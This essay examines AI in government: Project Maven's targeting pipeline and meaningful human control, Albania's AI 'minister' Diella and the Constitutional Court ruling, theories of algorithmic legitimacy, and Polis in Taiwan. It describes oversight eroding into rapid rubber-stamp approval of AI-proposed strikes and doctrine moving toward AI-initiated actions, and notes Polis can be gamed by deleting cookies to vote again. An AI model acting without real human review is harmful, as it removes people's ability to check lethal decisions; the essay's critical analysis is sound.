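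Google did some of the early work but let its contract lapse after its employees protested. The data company Palantir built the platform the military uses now, the Maven Smart System, which had about 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

### From sensor data to a strike order

Maven collects data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and displays it on one map. Image-recognition software draws yellow boxes around possible targets, and analysts check its labels. When a user selects a target, a second program recommends which available forces could strike it, based on factors such as distance and time. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Maven later added language models, which Manson says speed up the steps that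 lead to a decision. A former Maven official told her that they can also suggest courses of action. The language models don't find targets in the images.

This is machine assistance, because a person still approves each strike. But people used to do more of the work before that approval. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the military's decision cycle had included humans at six points. During her reporting in 2023 and 2024, software was replacing them at three, and at a fourth the human was becoming a supervisor. A rule that requires only a human signature at the end would have been satisfied both before and after this change.

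In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. If the output was the same, each person was responsible for about a hundred times as many targets.

### Where the figure of 5,000 targets a day comes from

Savage Minds reports that targeting output rose from fewer than 100 a day before Maven to more than 5,000 a day during the Iran war of 2026. It attributes the figures to an official who spoke to the magazine Wired and works at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the American military.

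CSIS reports a similar claim from Manson's book, in which an unnamed official of the same agency said that image recognition had sped up targeting tenfold and language models a further fivefold. Multiplying 100 targets a day by ten and then by five gives 5,000, so the two claims probably have the same origin. If so, the number describes how fast the system can work and is not a count from the war, since Manson seems to have finished the book before the war began.

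Counts of actual strikes are far lower than 5,000 a day. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, on 28 February. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The official may have used "output" to mean possible targets that the system could process, but it could also mean objects detected or strikes proposed. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war, so the 5,000 figure appears to rest on one anonymous official.

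Even the first day's thousand strikes are weak evidence of what the software can do. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says American forces were working from a list of targets that Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had long kept. The pace then eased, probably because commanders were saving long-range missiles that cost about $3.5 million each. So for part of the campaign, the supply of missiles seems to have limited the military more than the time needed to find targets.

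*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, gives better-defined numbers from Ukraine. It reports that the American army corps that used Maven to help the Ukrainians passed along 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest.

### How little time an approval can take

Suppose Maven produced 5,000 targets a day and 50 reviewers each worked 12 hours without a break. They would have 36,000 minutes between them, or 7.2 minutes for each target. If two people had to check every target separately, each would have 3.6 minutes. The same 50 people would have about an hour and three quarters for each target if there were 340 a day, roughly the rate of strikes in Iran.

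Seven minutes may be less of a loss than it sounds. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On that estimate, a job that took four hours contained only 7.2 minutes of analysis. If Maven collects the data properly, a reviewer could think about each target for as long as before and still finish in a fraction of the time. (An analyst who had to collect the data by hand might also have noticed that one source was three years old, which is harder to see on a finished map.)

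But a commander can also use the time saved to strike more targets. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm, "Accept. Accept. Accept." That officer was in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, because nothing would have happened without the approvals. Yet the officer barely deliberated, and automation bias makes it easier to start approving targets this way.

Faster software also creates pressure to delegate. Once it finds targets faster than people can review them, a headquarters is in much the same position as an office with too many benefit claims, and one option is to let the machine act unless someone objects. A headquarters under missile attack can't simply let its queue grow, as the office can, without endangering its own staff. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps that helped Ukraine, told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

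Commanders need to act quickly when the target is a moving launcher, but a building on an old target list will still be there tomorrow, so a commander who allows seven minutes to review it has chosen that pace. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The Arms Control Association cites a New York Times report that investigators had found the United States responsible. Al-Monitor cites media reports that the building had once been part of a military complex. It is unclear whether Maven was used to select it. But if an out-of-date record led to the strike, a reviewer with time to check a recent public map might have caught the mistake.

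### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons demand "meaningful human control", which is supposed to require more than a person pressing a button. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that its behavior changes when a morally important fact changes. The second, *tracing*, requires its actions to be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for what it does.

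A landmine shows why both conditions are necessary. The soldier who buries it may fully understand how it works and accept responsibility for it, which satisfies the second condition. But the mine explodes under a child as readily as under an enemy soldier, so it fails the first.

Applying the first condition to Maven means including the people who use it. The software takes account of some reasons that matter to a commander, such as how soon an aircraft could arrive, and the map can also show where civilians live. But if a family moved into an empty barracks last week, their presence can prevent a strike only if the data include it or a reviewer finds out. A reviewer with an hour and three quarters might find out, but an officer accepting targets in rapid succession almost certainly won't, so at that speed the system no longer responds to this reason not to strike.

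Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the systems are mainly used to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that they don't address whether more strikes lead to victory. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Chin and colleagues define control broadly, to include reliably achieving one's goals. By that definition, a government can lose some control over a war even if every machine works as instructed.

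The second condition is easier to meet on paper. American doctrine makes commanders responsible for what happens in their area. People also told Manson that Maven tags every piece of data, which could help investigators reconstruct a decision. Investigators could then identify who was responsible, but that person may not have understood the system. When the military first used Maven's algorithms in Somalia, more than half of the detections were wrong. Operators who knew this could treat each detection as a hint. About 80,000 people have started using the platform since May 2025, and some may have little idea how often the current software is wrong.

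Language models further divide understanding of the system between its developer and the military. The company that trains a model knows most about its weaknesses but may not see how the military uses it on classified networks. The commander sees that use but probably knows much less about the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require someone who both understands the system and is responsible for its use, and it is hard to say who that would be.

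By these criteria, staff can have meaningful control over the software when they approve a strike they have studied for days, and lose it later the same day when they accept a target every few seconds.

Militaries may also find it difficult to stop using an AI system. Maven's language functions ran on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of the model, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that his department had relied on a single AI supplier and could not easily switch to others on its classified networks.

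### The military's reply

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, NDTV). Analysts check the software's labels before a commander decides whether to strike.

Several levels of review help most when reviewers make mistakes independently. If two reviewers each miss one bad target in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss about one in a hundred. But if the second reviewer looks at the same screen and trusts the first one's approval, both could miss nearly one in ten.

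The military's supporters also argue that AI could make strikes more accurate. A member of the Maven team who saw American forces mistakenly attack their own side in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot". Another blamed Google's withdrawal for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, because the withdrawal had delayed the use of AI on drone video. Kraus accepts that AI can save lives by spotting civilians people miss, but thinks its overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

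*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no sign that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia during Maven's first deployment. Civilian harm in fact increased. The software may not have caused the increase, and it was much cruder than what the military uses now. Still, the claim that the newer version protects civilians needs to be supported with data from actual strikes.

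Better accuracy might not reduce the number of strikes that hit the wrong target if the total number of strikes grows. If the share that hit the wrong target fell from 4% to 1% while the total rose from 100 to 1,000, the number of wrong strikes would rise from four to ten.

### American policy and the international talks

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Manson points out that this implies something closer to supervision than to a human in the loop. Depending on what counts as appropriate, it could allow a weapon that selects its own targets after a person has switched it on. Yet officials often say that American policy requires a human in the loop, and one told NOTUS that the directive maintains this requirement (*The U.S. Military's AI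 Policy Is Up For Debate*).

The directive also requires realistic testing and training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). These requirements would help meet the second condition for meaningful control. However, the Department of Defense exempts systems that are not weapon systems, so the directive may not cover software that only recommends targets. When Manson asked General Donahue whether Maven was a weapons system, he wholeheartedly agreed that it was.

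In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The document, which Bloomberg reviewed, says that a human in the loop currently initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would be a shift from machine assistance to delegation. It also says that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries may require completely autonomous systems, but warns against over-reliance on AI.

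In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, it also told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego worries that the revision could shorten testing and weaken human judgement. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still called for an update to the definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued the new directive.

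Some senators want to specify what human judgement requires. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft law that would require operators to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft defines the human role more specifically than the current directive does, but the power to stop a weapon is little help if the operator has only seconds to use it.

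International talks have achieved less. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he considers "morally repugnant". But the Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have not agreed on how to define these weapons. Kraus wrote in July 2026 that more than a decade of effort at the United Nations had not even produced a consensus on what "autonomy" means.

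A ban might not cover Maven, because a person approves each strike. Rules on how people approve strikes would matter more. Manson wants the military to disclose how many sources it uses to check each target and how long it spends on each decision, which would show whether reviewers in Iran had hours or seconds.

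## Albania's AI minister and the legitimacy of machine rule

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to a computer program called Diella, after the Albanian word for sun. Dawn reported his claim that Diella would take all the decisions on public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for state contracts, and make the tenders "100 per cent corruption-free". He seemed to promise the opposite of what the Pentagon does, which insists that a commander makes every decision to strike, however fast the software works.

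### From a services portal to the cabinet

Diella started 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal, according to Courthouse News' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025). The National Agency for Information Society, which manages the state's digital infrastructure, built it with help from Microsoft. JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reproduces the government's description, which lists 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 documents with Diella's digital seal. These figures describe help-desk work and do not include any evaluation of bids.

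Rama had won the 2025 election on a promise to take Albania into the European Union by 2030, and the EU wants the country to deal with its corruption first. He likes to call Albania a country of cousins, where everybody knows somebody, and argues that technology can't be swayed by friendship or a coffee. Appointing an AI minister therefore looks like an attempt to make up for a lack of trust.

It is less clear how many decisions Rama meant to take away from officials. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* quotes him denying that the government was delegating final decisions and saying that Diella would only process data quickly and supply answers. That would be assistance rather than delegation, in which Diella would take all the decisions on tenders. The legal documents were also closer to assistance. Two presidential decrees made the prime minister responsible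 for setting up and running a "virtual minister", and Rama cited this responsibility when he gave Diella the floor in parliament, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

Parliament saw a video of a computer-generated woman in folk costume. Critics had called the appointment unconstitutional, and the avatar replied that "the real danger to constitutions has never been the machines". Dawn noted that it was unclear how the video had been generated or where the speech came from. Somebody presumably wrote the words or the prompt that produced them, but the audience could not tell who, even though the project was about transparency.

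### What Diella has done with tenders

There is very little public evidence that Diella has done anything in procurement. Digital Watch's *Diella 2.0 set to deliver 83 new AI assistants* reports that it oversees certain state technology contracts, but this is unconfirmed, and "oversees" could mean blocking awards or just filing paperwork. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País that Diella is supposed to detect irregularities among bidders and determine whether they qualify to compete. In early 2026, he thought it was too soon to assess Diella. Neither account identifies a contract that Diella has awarded, and it is unclear who checks its output.

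Even software that scored bids perfectly would handle only part of a tender. Suppose the state wants to build a road. Officials write the requirements, companies bid, somebody scores the bids, and officials later approve changes to the price. If an official requires a type of paving machine that only his cousin's company owns, the software will correctly find only one eligible bidder. If a company wins with a low bid and a friendly official doubles the price a year later, the software will still have scored the original bids correctly.

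By February 2026 Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime had put the director of the agency that runs Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest. El País reports that the allegations range from rigging tenders to kidnapping and intimidating a businessman to make him withdraw from one. The allegations are unproven, and there is no indication that Diella handled any of the tenders. If the claim about the businessman is true, it describes a kind of corruption that scoring software would miss, because a bidder who is forced out leaves no bid to score. Human prosecutors brought the case, and Hoxhaj credits their office with leading the fight against high-level corruption.

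Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, worries that AI could become a black box that centralises power when the system around it lacks integrity. Her worry has some basis, because the prime minister is formally responsible for the software meant to prevent corruption in his own government's contracts. An outside auditor with access to every score would weaken this objection, as would a right for losing bidders to see how the software had ranked them.

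### Why the court turned the deputies away

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the two decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister duties that have no basis in the constitution or in law. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its full reasons on 9 November.

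Albania's Constitutional Court rejected the Democratic Party's request concerning the "virtual minister" Diella because it found no ground on which it could hear the case. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reprints the court's notice, which considers three possible grounds. The court can review general rules, such as a regulation that applies to every ministry, but the challenged provisions were addressed only to the prime minister. It can settle disputes over powers between state institutions, but the deputies were not party to such a dispute, and no one had directly harmed their powers. It can also review whether someone was eligible for a constitutional office, but it found no office-holder to review in this case.

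That last finding depends on what Diella is. The court described it as an AI platform for processing procurement data faster, without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. In the decision, which *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes at length, the court concluded that the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to a program. Diella is not a ministry either, since it has no staff structure, property or legal responsibility of its own.

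The deputies had objected that Diella could not be a minister because it is not a person, but this argument worked against them. The court agreed that Diella is not a person, and inferred that nobody had appointed a minister whose eligibility the court could examine.

The decrees remain in force, but the court never examined the merits of the deputies' arguments, so it did not declare the appointment constitutional. Rama can keep the program and its title, but he cannot cite the decision as approval. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), they thought the court should have ruled on the merits because a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also thought that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised,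 and so was more than a matter of image.

On AI in government more generally, the majority held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. These belong to the body or official given them by the constitution and the law, which also remains responsible for them and cannot use technology as an excuse to avoid that responsibility. According to Radio Nacional (2026), the safeguards the court wants include a clear legal basis, human oversight (which EU law also requires for some systems), protection against bias, and the ability to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

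In a tender, this would mean the ministry answers for the award. If the ministry gives a road contract to the company Diella ranked first and the runner-up sues, the ministry has to defend the choice and can't blame the software. But under this principle an official could still approve the top-ranked bid every time without reading the others, much as Dutch grants officials approved their computer's decisions.

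It is also unclear how far these statements are binding, because the court made them in a case whose merits it declined to examine. One judge agreed with the result but thought the majority needed only to find that the provisions were not general rules. He warned that ruling on grounds the deputies had never raised could make it harder for people to raise them in court later.

### Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

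Even if Diella awarded a thousand contracts over five years, independent auditors found no bribes, and roads cost a fifth less than before, the court's answer would be the same. That answer depends on who holds powers under Albanian law. But a parliament can change the law, and whether it should is a question about legitimacy.

Danaher distinguishes three views of what makes a decision procedure legitimate. On the first, only results count, so a procedure is legitimate to the extent that it does things like reduce crime or increase well-being. On the second, only the procedure itself counts, including whether the people affected can understand it and contribute. Danaher prefers the third, which combines the two, because each has ugly implications on its own. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this led to more accurate verdicts. A purely procedural view would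 leave no grounds for criticizing a respectful and inclusive process that reliably led to disaster.

The philosopher David Estlund saw that anyone who cares about results faces an argument for *epistocracy*, rule by those who know best. As Danaher sets it out, the argument runs like this:

1. There are good and bad outcomes that do not depend on the procedure, and we should judge the legitimacy of procedures by them.
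2. In any society, some people know more than others about which outcomes are good and how to reach them.
3. If there are such people, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. So procedures are more likely to be legitimate when authority is concentrated in a group of experts.

Estlund accepts much of this argument but denies that knowledge gives someone authority. A hydrologist may be right that the flood wall should go through Ben's orchard, and Ben would be wise to listen to her, but being right does not entitle her to build it there. To have authority over Ben, she needs a justification he can understand and could not reasonably reject. Estlund thinks rule by experts fails this test because most people may be unable to understand the experts' reasons, and people can reasonably suspect any group that claims to know best, even if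 the group is right.

Estlund mostly had in mind a stable class of superior people. Danaher, following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, points out that the argument also covers a group that knows best about one subject for a limited time. If the "experts" can be that narrow and temporary, the argument can cover a machine too. Someone who wants software to award contracts because it picks better companies is likewise arguing that superior knowledge justifies authority.

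### The threat of algocracy

Danaher argues that legitimate decision procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them. He thinks growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both, and so threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. He separates this worry from the more familiar one about privacy, because a government could collect everyone's data openly and with their consent and still reach decisions that nobody understands.

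The demand that citizens understand how they are governed needs some limit, since few could follow the source code of a tax system. But Danaher thinks it isn't enough for them to know roughly what a system is for, such as finding likely tax evaders, because a state that treats citizens as moral equals can't coerce them with only a general assurance that its method works. They must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind it. A taxpayer would need to know, for instance, that cash income and a recent change of address had raised their risk score, but would not need to see every line of the code.

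The other premise could be false if governments chose software that people can follow. Danaher gives three reasons this is difficult. Companies treat their methods as trade secrets, and agencies hide theirs so that people can't game them. Systems that learn from data form their own rules, which even their programmers may not be able to explain. New programs also usually run on top of older ones written by other teams, so understanding any single program isn't enough.

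Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse to illustrate how this can happen without people noticing. Most storekeepers put books with books and lamps with lamps. To save space, Amazon's software put each item wherever there was room and recorded the location. Workers understood the purpose, but they could no longer find anything without the software's guidance. Danaher fears that public institutions could go the same way, adopting systems for good reasons until officials and citizens can't find their way around without them.

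Danaher accepts that the people who commission and write the software are often the real rulers at first. But systems can develop beyond what their designers understand. If they don't, the public is ruled by experts instead of machines, and Estlund rejected rule by experts.

### Why Danaher doubts both resistance and accommodation

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov urges people to resist the systems by blocking or dismantling them. Danaher doubts that this is practical, since the technology is everywhere and people have stopped noticing it. More importantly, he doubts that it is right. Software that helps an understaffed tax office find evaders can raise money for more public services. Software might also be fairer than an official with unconscious prejudices, as the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued, though Danaher adds that designers can build their own prejudices into it. The Dutch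 benefits model, for example, raised the risk score of people without Dutch nationality.

He then looks for ways to keep the machines while keeping people involved. One is to give people a right to human review, but this fails if the reviewer can't understand the system either. If only specialists can understand it, ordinary citizens and the courts still depend on them.

Another option is to improve citizens' thinking. Danaher argued in an earlier paper that drugs or brain implants could help people process more information and control their biases. He now thinks that modest improvements would narrow the gap between citizens and experts but not between people and machines. The technologies would also have to exist, be available to everyone and come with a great deal of education.

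A third idea is for citizens to watch the authorities with their own cameras and recorders. A woman who films her visit to the benefits office can prove what the clerk said to her, but the film doesn't show why a model gave her file a high score.

Danaher's last option is to give each citizen an algorithm as a partner. His evidence came from chess, where teams of humans and computers were then playing better than either alone. But strong players often made poor partners because they second-guessed the computer too much. Success therefore seemed to require more deference to the machine, which is what worries Danaher. The algorithms would also need data that large organisations control, and most people would have to rely on someone else to build their algorithm. Merging minds with machines would go further, but it is speculative and might change people so much that the ideal of individual participation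 no longer made sense.

This option looks more realistic than it did when Danaher wrote, since millions of people now use AI assistants. An assistant can explain a refusal letter and draft an appeal. But it can only guess how a secret model works, and a confident guess may leave the applicant worse informed than no explanation would. The assistant helps most if the agency has to disclose the factors behind its decision, so this option depends partly on the right to review that Danaher found insufficient.

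He doesn't reach a solution, but his best hope is to combine a law that limits governments to systems experts can review with enhancement that lets ordinary people keep up with the experts. He thinks the law would be fairly easy to pass but is much less sure about the enhancement.

### Whether opacity is the real problem

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that Danaher oversimplifies, because opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads a government to violate people's rights or its obligations to them.

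Two models whose choices nobody can explain illustrate the difference. One decides the order in which a city repairs its street lamps, and the other refuses disability benefits. If the lamps get repaired at a reasonable pace everywhere, it is hard to say whom the first model has wronged. A woman whom the second refuses can't tell whether it misread her medical record or penalized her for her age, so she can't use her right to appeal. Danaher's requirement that people comprehend decisions would count against both models, although only the second seems to do serious damage.

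The paper then argues that a minister has a duty to give reasons, but a program doesn't seem to be the kind of thing that has duties. If opacity is wrong only because it breaches duties, the objection may not apply to an algorithmic ruler at all. The paper concludes that the standards developed for human governments apply less forcefully to machines, and that philosophers need a new explanation of what is wrong with being ruled by one. It does not conclude that such rule would be legitimate.

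The Albanian court's principle suggests a way round this, at least while people run the state. If every public power stays with an official or a body, so does the duty to give reasons. An official who refuses a benefit because of a score nobody can explain has then broken that duty, whatever is true of the software. Rama's title for Diella was unhelpful because it encouraged people to see the software as responsible, rather than the officials who use it.

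A different reply is that human government is opaque too. Few people could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, and the Dutch officials who once judged whether students were gifted enough for a grant might have struggled to explain their decisions. People may also give reasons that are not their real ones. Danaher concedes that citizens already depend on experts to explain things to them and often to decide for them. But he argues that citizens should escape this compromise if they can, and that machines could make it worse by widening the gap between those who control the data and everyone else.

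The reply does show that legitimacy can't require full comprehension, since hardly any modern state would then be legitimate. A machine should be judged by whether it leaves people better or worse able to challenge a decision than the office it replaces. By this measure, a published scoring rule might be better than a secretive committee. But a tribunal can summon officials, ask them questions nobody anticipated and compare their answers with those of their colleagues, none of which it can do with an unexplained score.

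A more basic objection is that procedures should be judged by their results. Passengers let air traffic systems they don't understand route their flights, and would not want an airport to use a worse system just so that they could understand it. If Diella saved a fifth of the road budget, Albanians might reasonably prefer the extra roads that money could build to an explanation of its decisions.

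This argument is most persuasive where people agree on what counts as a good result and can measure it. Tenders partly meet these conditions, since an auditor can compare prices, delays and repairs. The decision to build a road instead of a hospital doesn't, because people disagree about what they want, and a machine can't be better than they are at reaching a goal they haven't agreed on. Even for tenders, somebody independent has to measure the results, and Rama claimed complete success before there were any. Good results could justify giving a machine a narrow task for a limited period, but they are a much weaker case for making it a minister.

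### Landemore's case for including everyone

Both Estlund and Danaher argue as if the experts or the machine might decide better. The political theorist Hélène Landemore questions this in her book *Democratic Reason* (2013). She agrees that political decisions can be better or worse, but argues that a large and inclusive group will often make better ones than a few of the most able people, because its members see problems in different ways.

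She draws partly on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which people take turns to improve a solution, each passing it on when their own methods run out. Imagine a junction with 12 accidents a year. One traffic engineer could cut this to eight by retiming the lights. Adding two engineers with the same training, or even ten more, would not reduce it further, because they all know the same methods. A bus driver working alone could cut the 12 accidents to nine by moving a bus stop that blocks the view, and a school caretaker could cut them to ten by moving a crossing to where children actually cross. If one engineer, the driver and the caretaker work together, and their improvements add up, they get down to three.

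In this example, it is obvious afterwards who had something to contribute. Landemore argues for including everyone on the grounds that a society usually can't know this beforehand, because it doesn't know which problems are coming. She also relies on the jury theorem, which shows when majorities are more reliable than individuals.

The model has demanding conditions. Participants must be reasonably competent, recognise an improvement when they see one and want the same thing. Including more people will not help if they all share a prejudice against the neighbourhood where the accidents happen. Real expert panels may also be more varied than three engineers from the same school.

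Her argument also applies to machines. If every ministry buys the same model, the government is in effect relying on a single adviser, whose blind spots affect every decision. But a machine that detects things people miss could be a useful addition to a group, which would be a reason to add it to a citizens' panel rather than replace the panel with it.

But Landemore's argument in that book depends on results. If a machine consistently made better decisions than inclusive groups, even on unfamiliar problems, her argument would support handing decisions to the machine. Estlund's objection would still apply, since he never claimed that the public knows best.

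## Software that finds agreement: Polis in Taiwan and the Habermas Machine

Landemore's case for including everyone is hard to put into practice because ten thousand people can't talk an issue through in an evening the way ten can. A referendum reaches all ten thousand, but only lets them choose between options that somebody else has written. Stafford Beer's dial didn't let people express their views in words.

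Polis and the Habermas Machine both start from what people write. Polis, which dates from 2012, lets people vote on one another's short statements and looks for statements that opposing groups both support. The Habermas Machine, a research system that Google DeepMind presented in 2024, uses language models to draft a statement that a whole group might endorse. Both assist collective decision-making without deciding anything themselves, but they can still influence what people appear to agree on.

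### How Polis ranks statements

In Polis, an organiser called the convener opens a conversation with a question and some statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone. The developers say the system discourages trolling (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021).

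The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. The software reduces this table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together, then divides the participants into two to five groups. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 conversations with at least 100 voters each. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements. The largest, for a German left-wing movement called Aufstehen, had more than 33,000 participants.

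Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, calls *group-informed consensus* the core metric of Polis. For each group, the software estimates how likely a member is to agree with a statement, and then multiplies the estimates together:

group-informed consensus = the product, over all groups, of (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added numbers keep a few early votes from counting too much. If only one member of a group has voted, and that member agreed, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1. If nobody has voted, it is 1/2.

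Suppose 1,000 people fall into a group of 800 and a group of 200, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Support in the group of 800 | Support in the group of 200 | Support overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 720 (90%) | 40 (20%) | 76% | 721/802 × 41/202 ≈ 0.18 |
| Statement B | 560 (70%) | 140 (70%) | 70% | 561/802 × 141/202 ≈ 0.49 |

A majority count ranks A first, but the formula ranks B first by a wide margin because low support in any one group lowers the product.

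This protects minorities, but it also nearly gives each group a veto. If all 200 people in the small group rejected B, its score would fall to about 0.003, although 56% of all participants would still support it. An organised minority could use this to block proposals. Polis makes that easier because it recognises participants by a browser cookie, so someone who deletes the cookie can vote again as a new participant.

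The ranking also depends on how the software draws the groups. If it had split the same people into two halves, each with 400 members of the large group and 100 of the small one, A would have 76% support in both halves, score 0.58 and beat B. The software would be unlikely to choose this split if people disagreed mainly about A, but it groups people by their votes on all of the many statements in a conversation.

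### Taiwan after the Sunflower Movement

In 2014 students occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade agreement with China, at the start of the mass protests known as the Sunflower Movement. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, a case study from the organisation behind Polis, says the protesters demanded better ways of making public decisions and the government gave in. That December, according to Participedia, the minister Jaclyn Tsai asked volunteers at a hackathon to build a platform where the whole nation could discuss policy. The volunteers belonged to g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of programmers and activists. They built vTaiwan, which combined online tools such as Polis with meetings between officials, experts, companies and citizens.

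This fits the argument from crisis fairly well, because the protests came before the tool and the government responded to a lack of trust by involving more people in its decisions.

The first test, in August 2015, was about Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without taxi licences. The consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: Carrying Passengers in Private Cars"), asked whether UberX should obey the same laws as taxis and car-rental firms. It told participants to begin each statement with "I feel" and not to ask questions. It said the aim was to find views that different camps shared, not to count how many people held each view. The organisers would then ask the transport ministry to respond, it added.

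Nesta, a British innovation foundation, credits vTaiwan with several items in the ride-sharing rules that followed. It also lists among the results a law on closely held companies, which parliament passed, and the settlement of a dispute over selling alcohol online.

The conflict over Uber continued after the consultation. In December 2016 parliament sharply raised the penalties for running an illegal transport business (Taipei Times, 2016). Uber started working with car-rental companies, but this did not satisfy the taxi drivers, and the ministry drew up a rule to separate rental cars from taxis. In April 2019 Amit Jain of Uber asked Audrey Tang, the digital minister, for advice on the rule (transcript in SayIt, *Meeting with Amit Jain*, 2019). The rule, known as the "Uber Clause", took effect that December, and Uber promised to work more with taxi fleets and rental firms (Taipei Times,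 2019). The public consultation seems to have influenced the rules, but ordinary lawmaking and lobbying went on for another four years.

The usual summary of vTaiwan's record may greatly overstate how many people took part. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, write that it has engaged over 200,000 participants and contributed to 26 pieces of legislation. But People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* gives 200,000 as the size of the mailing list in 2020, and many people on a mailing list never vote on anything. "Contributed to" is also vague, since it could mean drafting a clause of a law or holding one meeting about it.

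### Why vTaiwan faded

Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, said the platform had not been used for any major decision since 2018. He said this was because the government doesn't have to adopt the recommendations, so "legislators don't take it seriously". Noveck quotes him from the Daily Beast in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*

The Computational Democracy Project's page still describes a government programme in which officials must take part. People Powered describes a much smaller effort, with five to seven active volunteers, about 50 participants at each event and no direct government support. Most participants are well educated and aged between 20 and 40. The volunteers still have some influence. They held a meeting on AI regulation in December 2024, and their coordinator says the National Human Rights Commission included some of the results in its recommendations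 on a draft AI law.

Taiwan's government did keep a different tool, a petition website called Join. According to the Computational Democracy Project, more than half the population has interacted with it. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* finds that officials answer petitions quickly and thoroughly, but petitioners and officials have little in-depth discussion.

Higgs's ratchet suggests that a government will keep what it adopts in a crisis. The 2014 protests led Taiwan's government to try vTaiwan, where officials were asked to work out policy together with the public, but it later let vTaiwan go and kept the tool that requires officials to reply. This may be because vTaiwan took more effort, or because it threatened officials' freedom to decide.

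### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Polis can only rank statements that people have written, so it won't supply a good compromise if none of them has thought of one. The Habermas Machine is supposed to fill this gap. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

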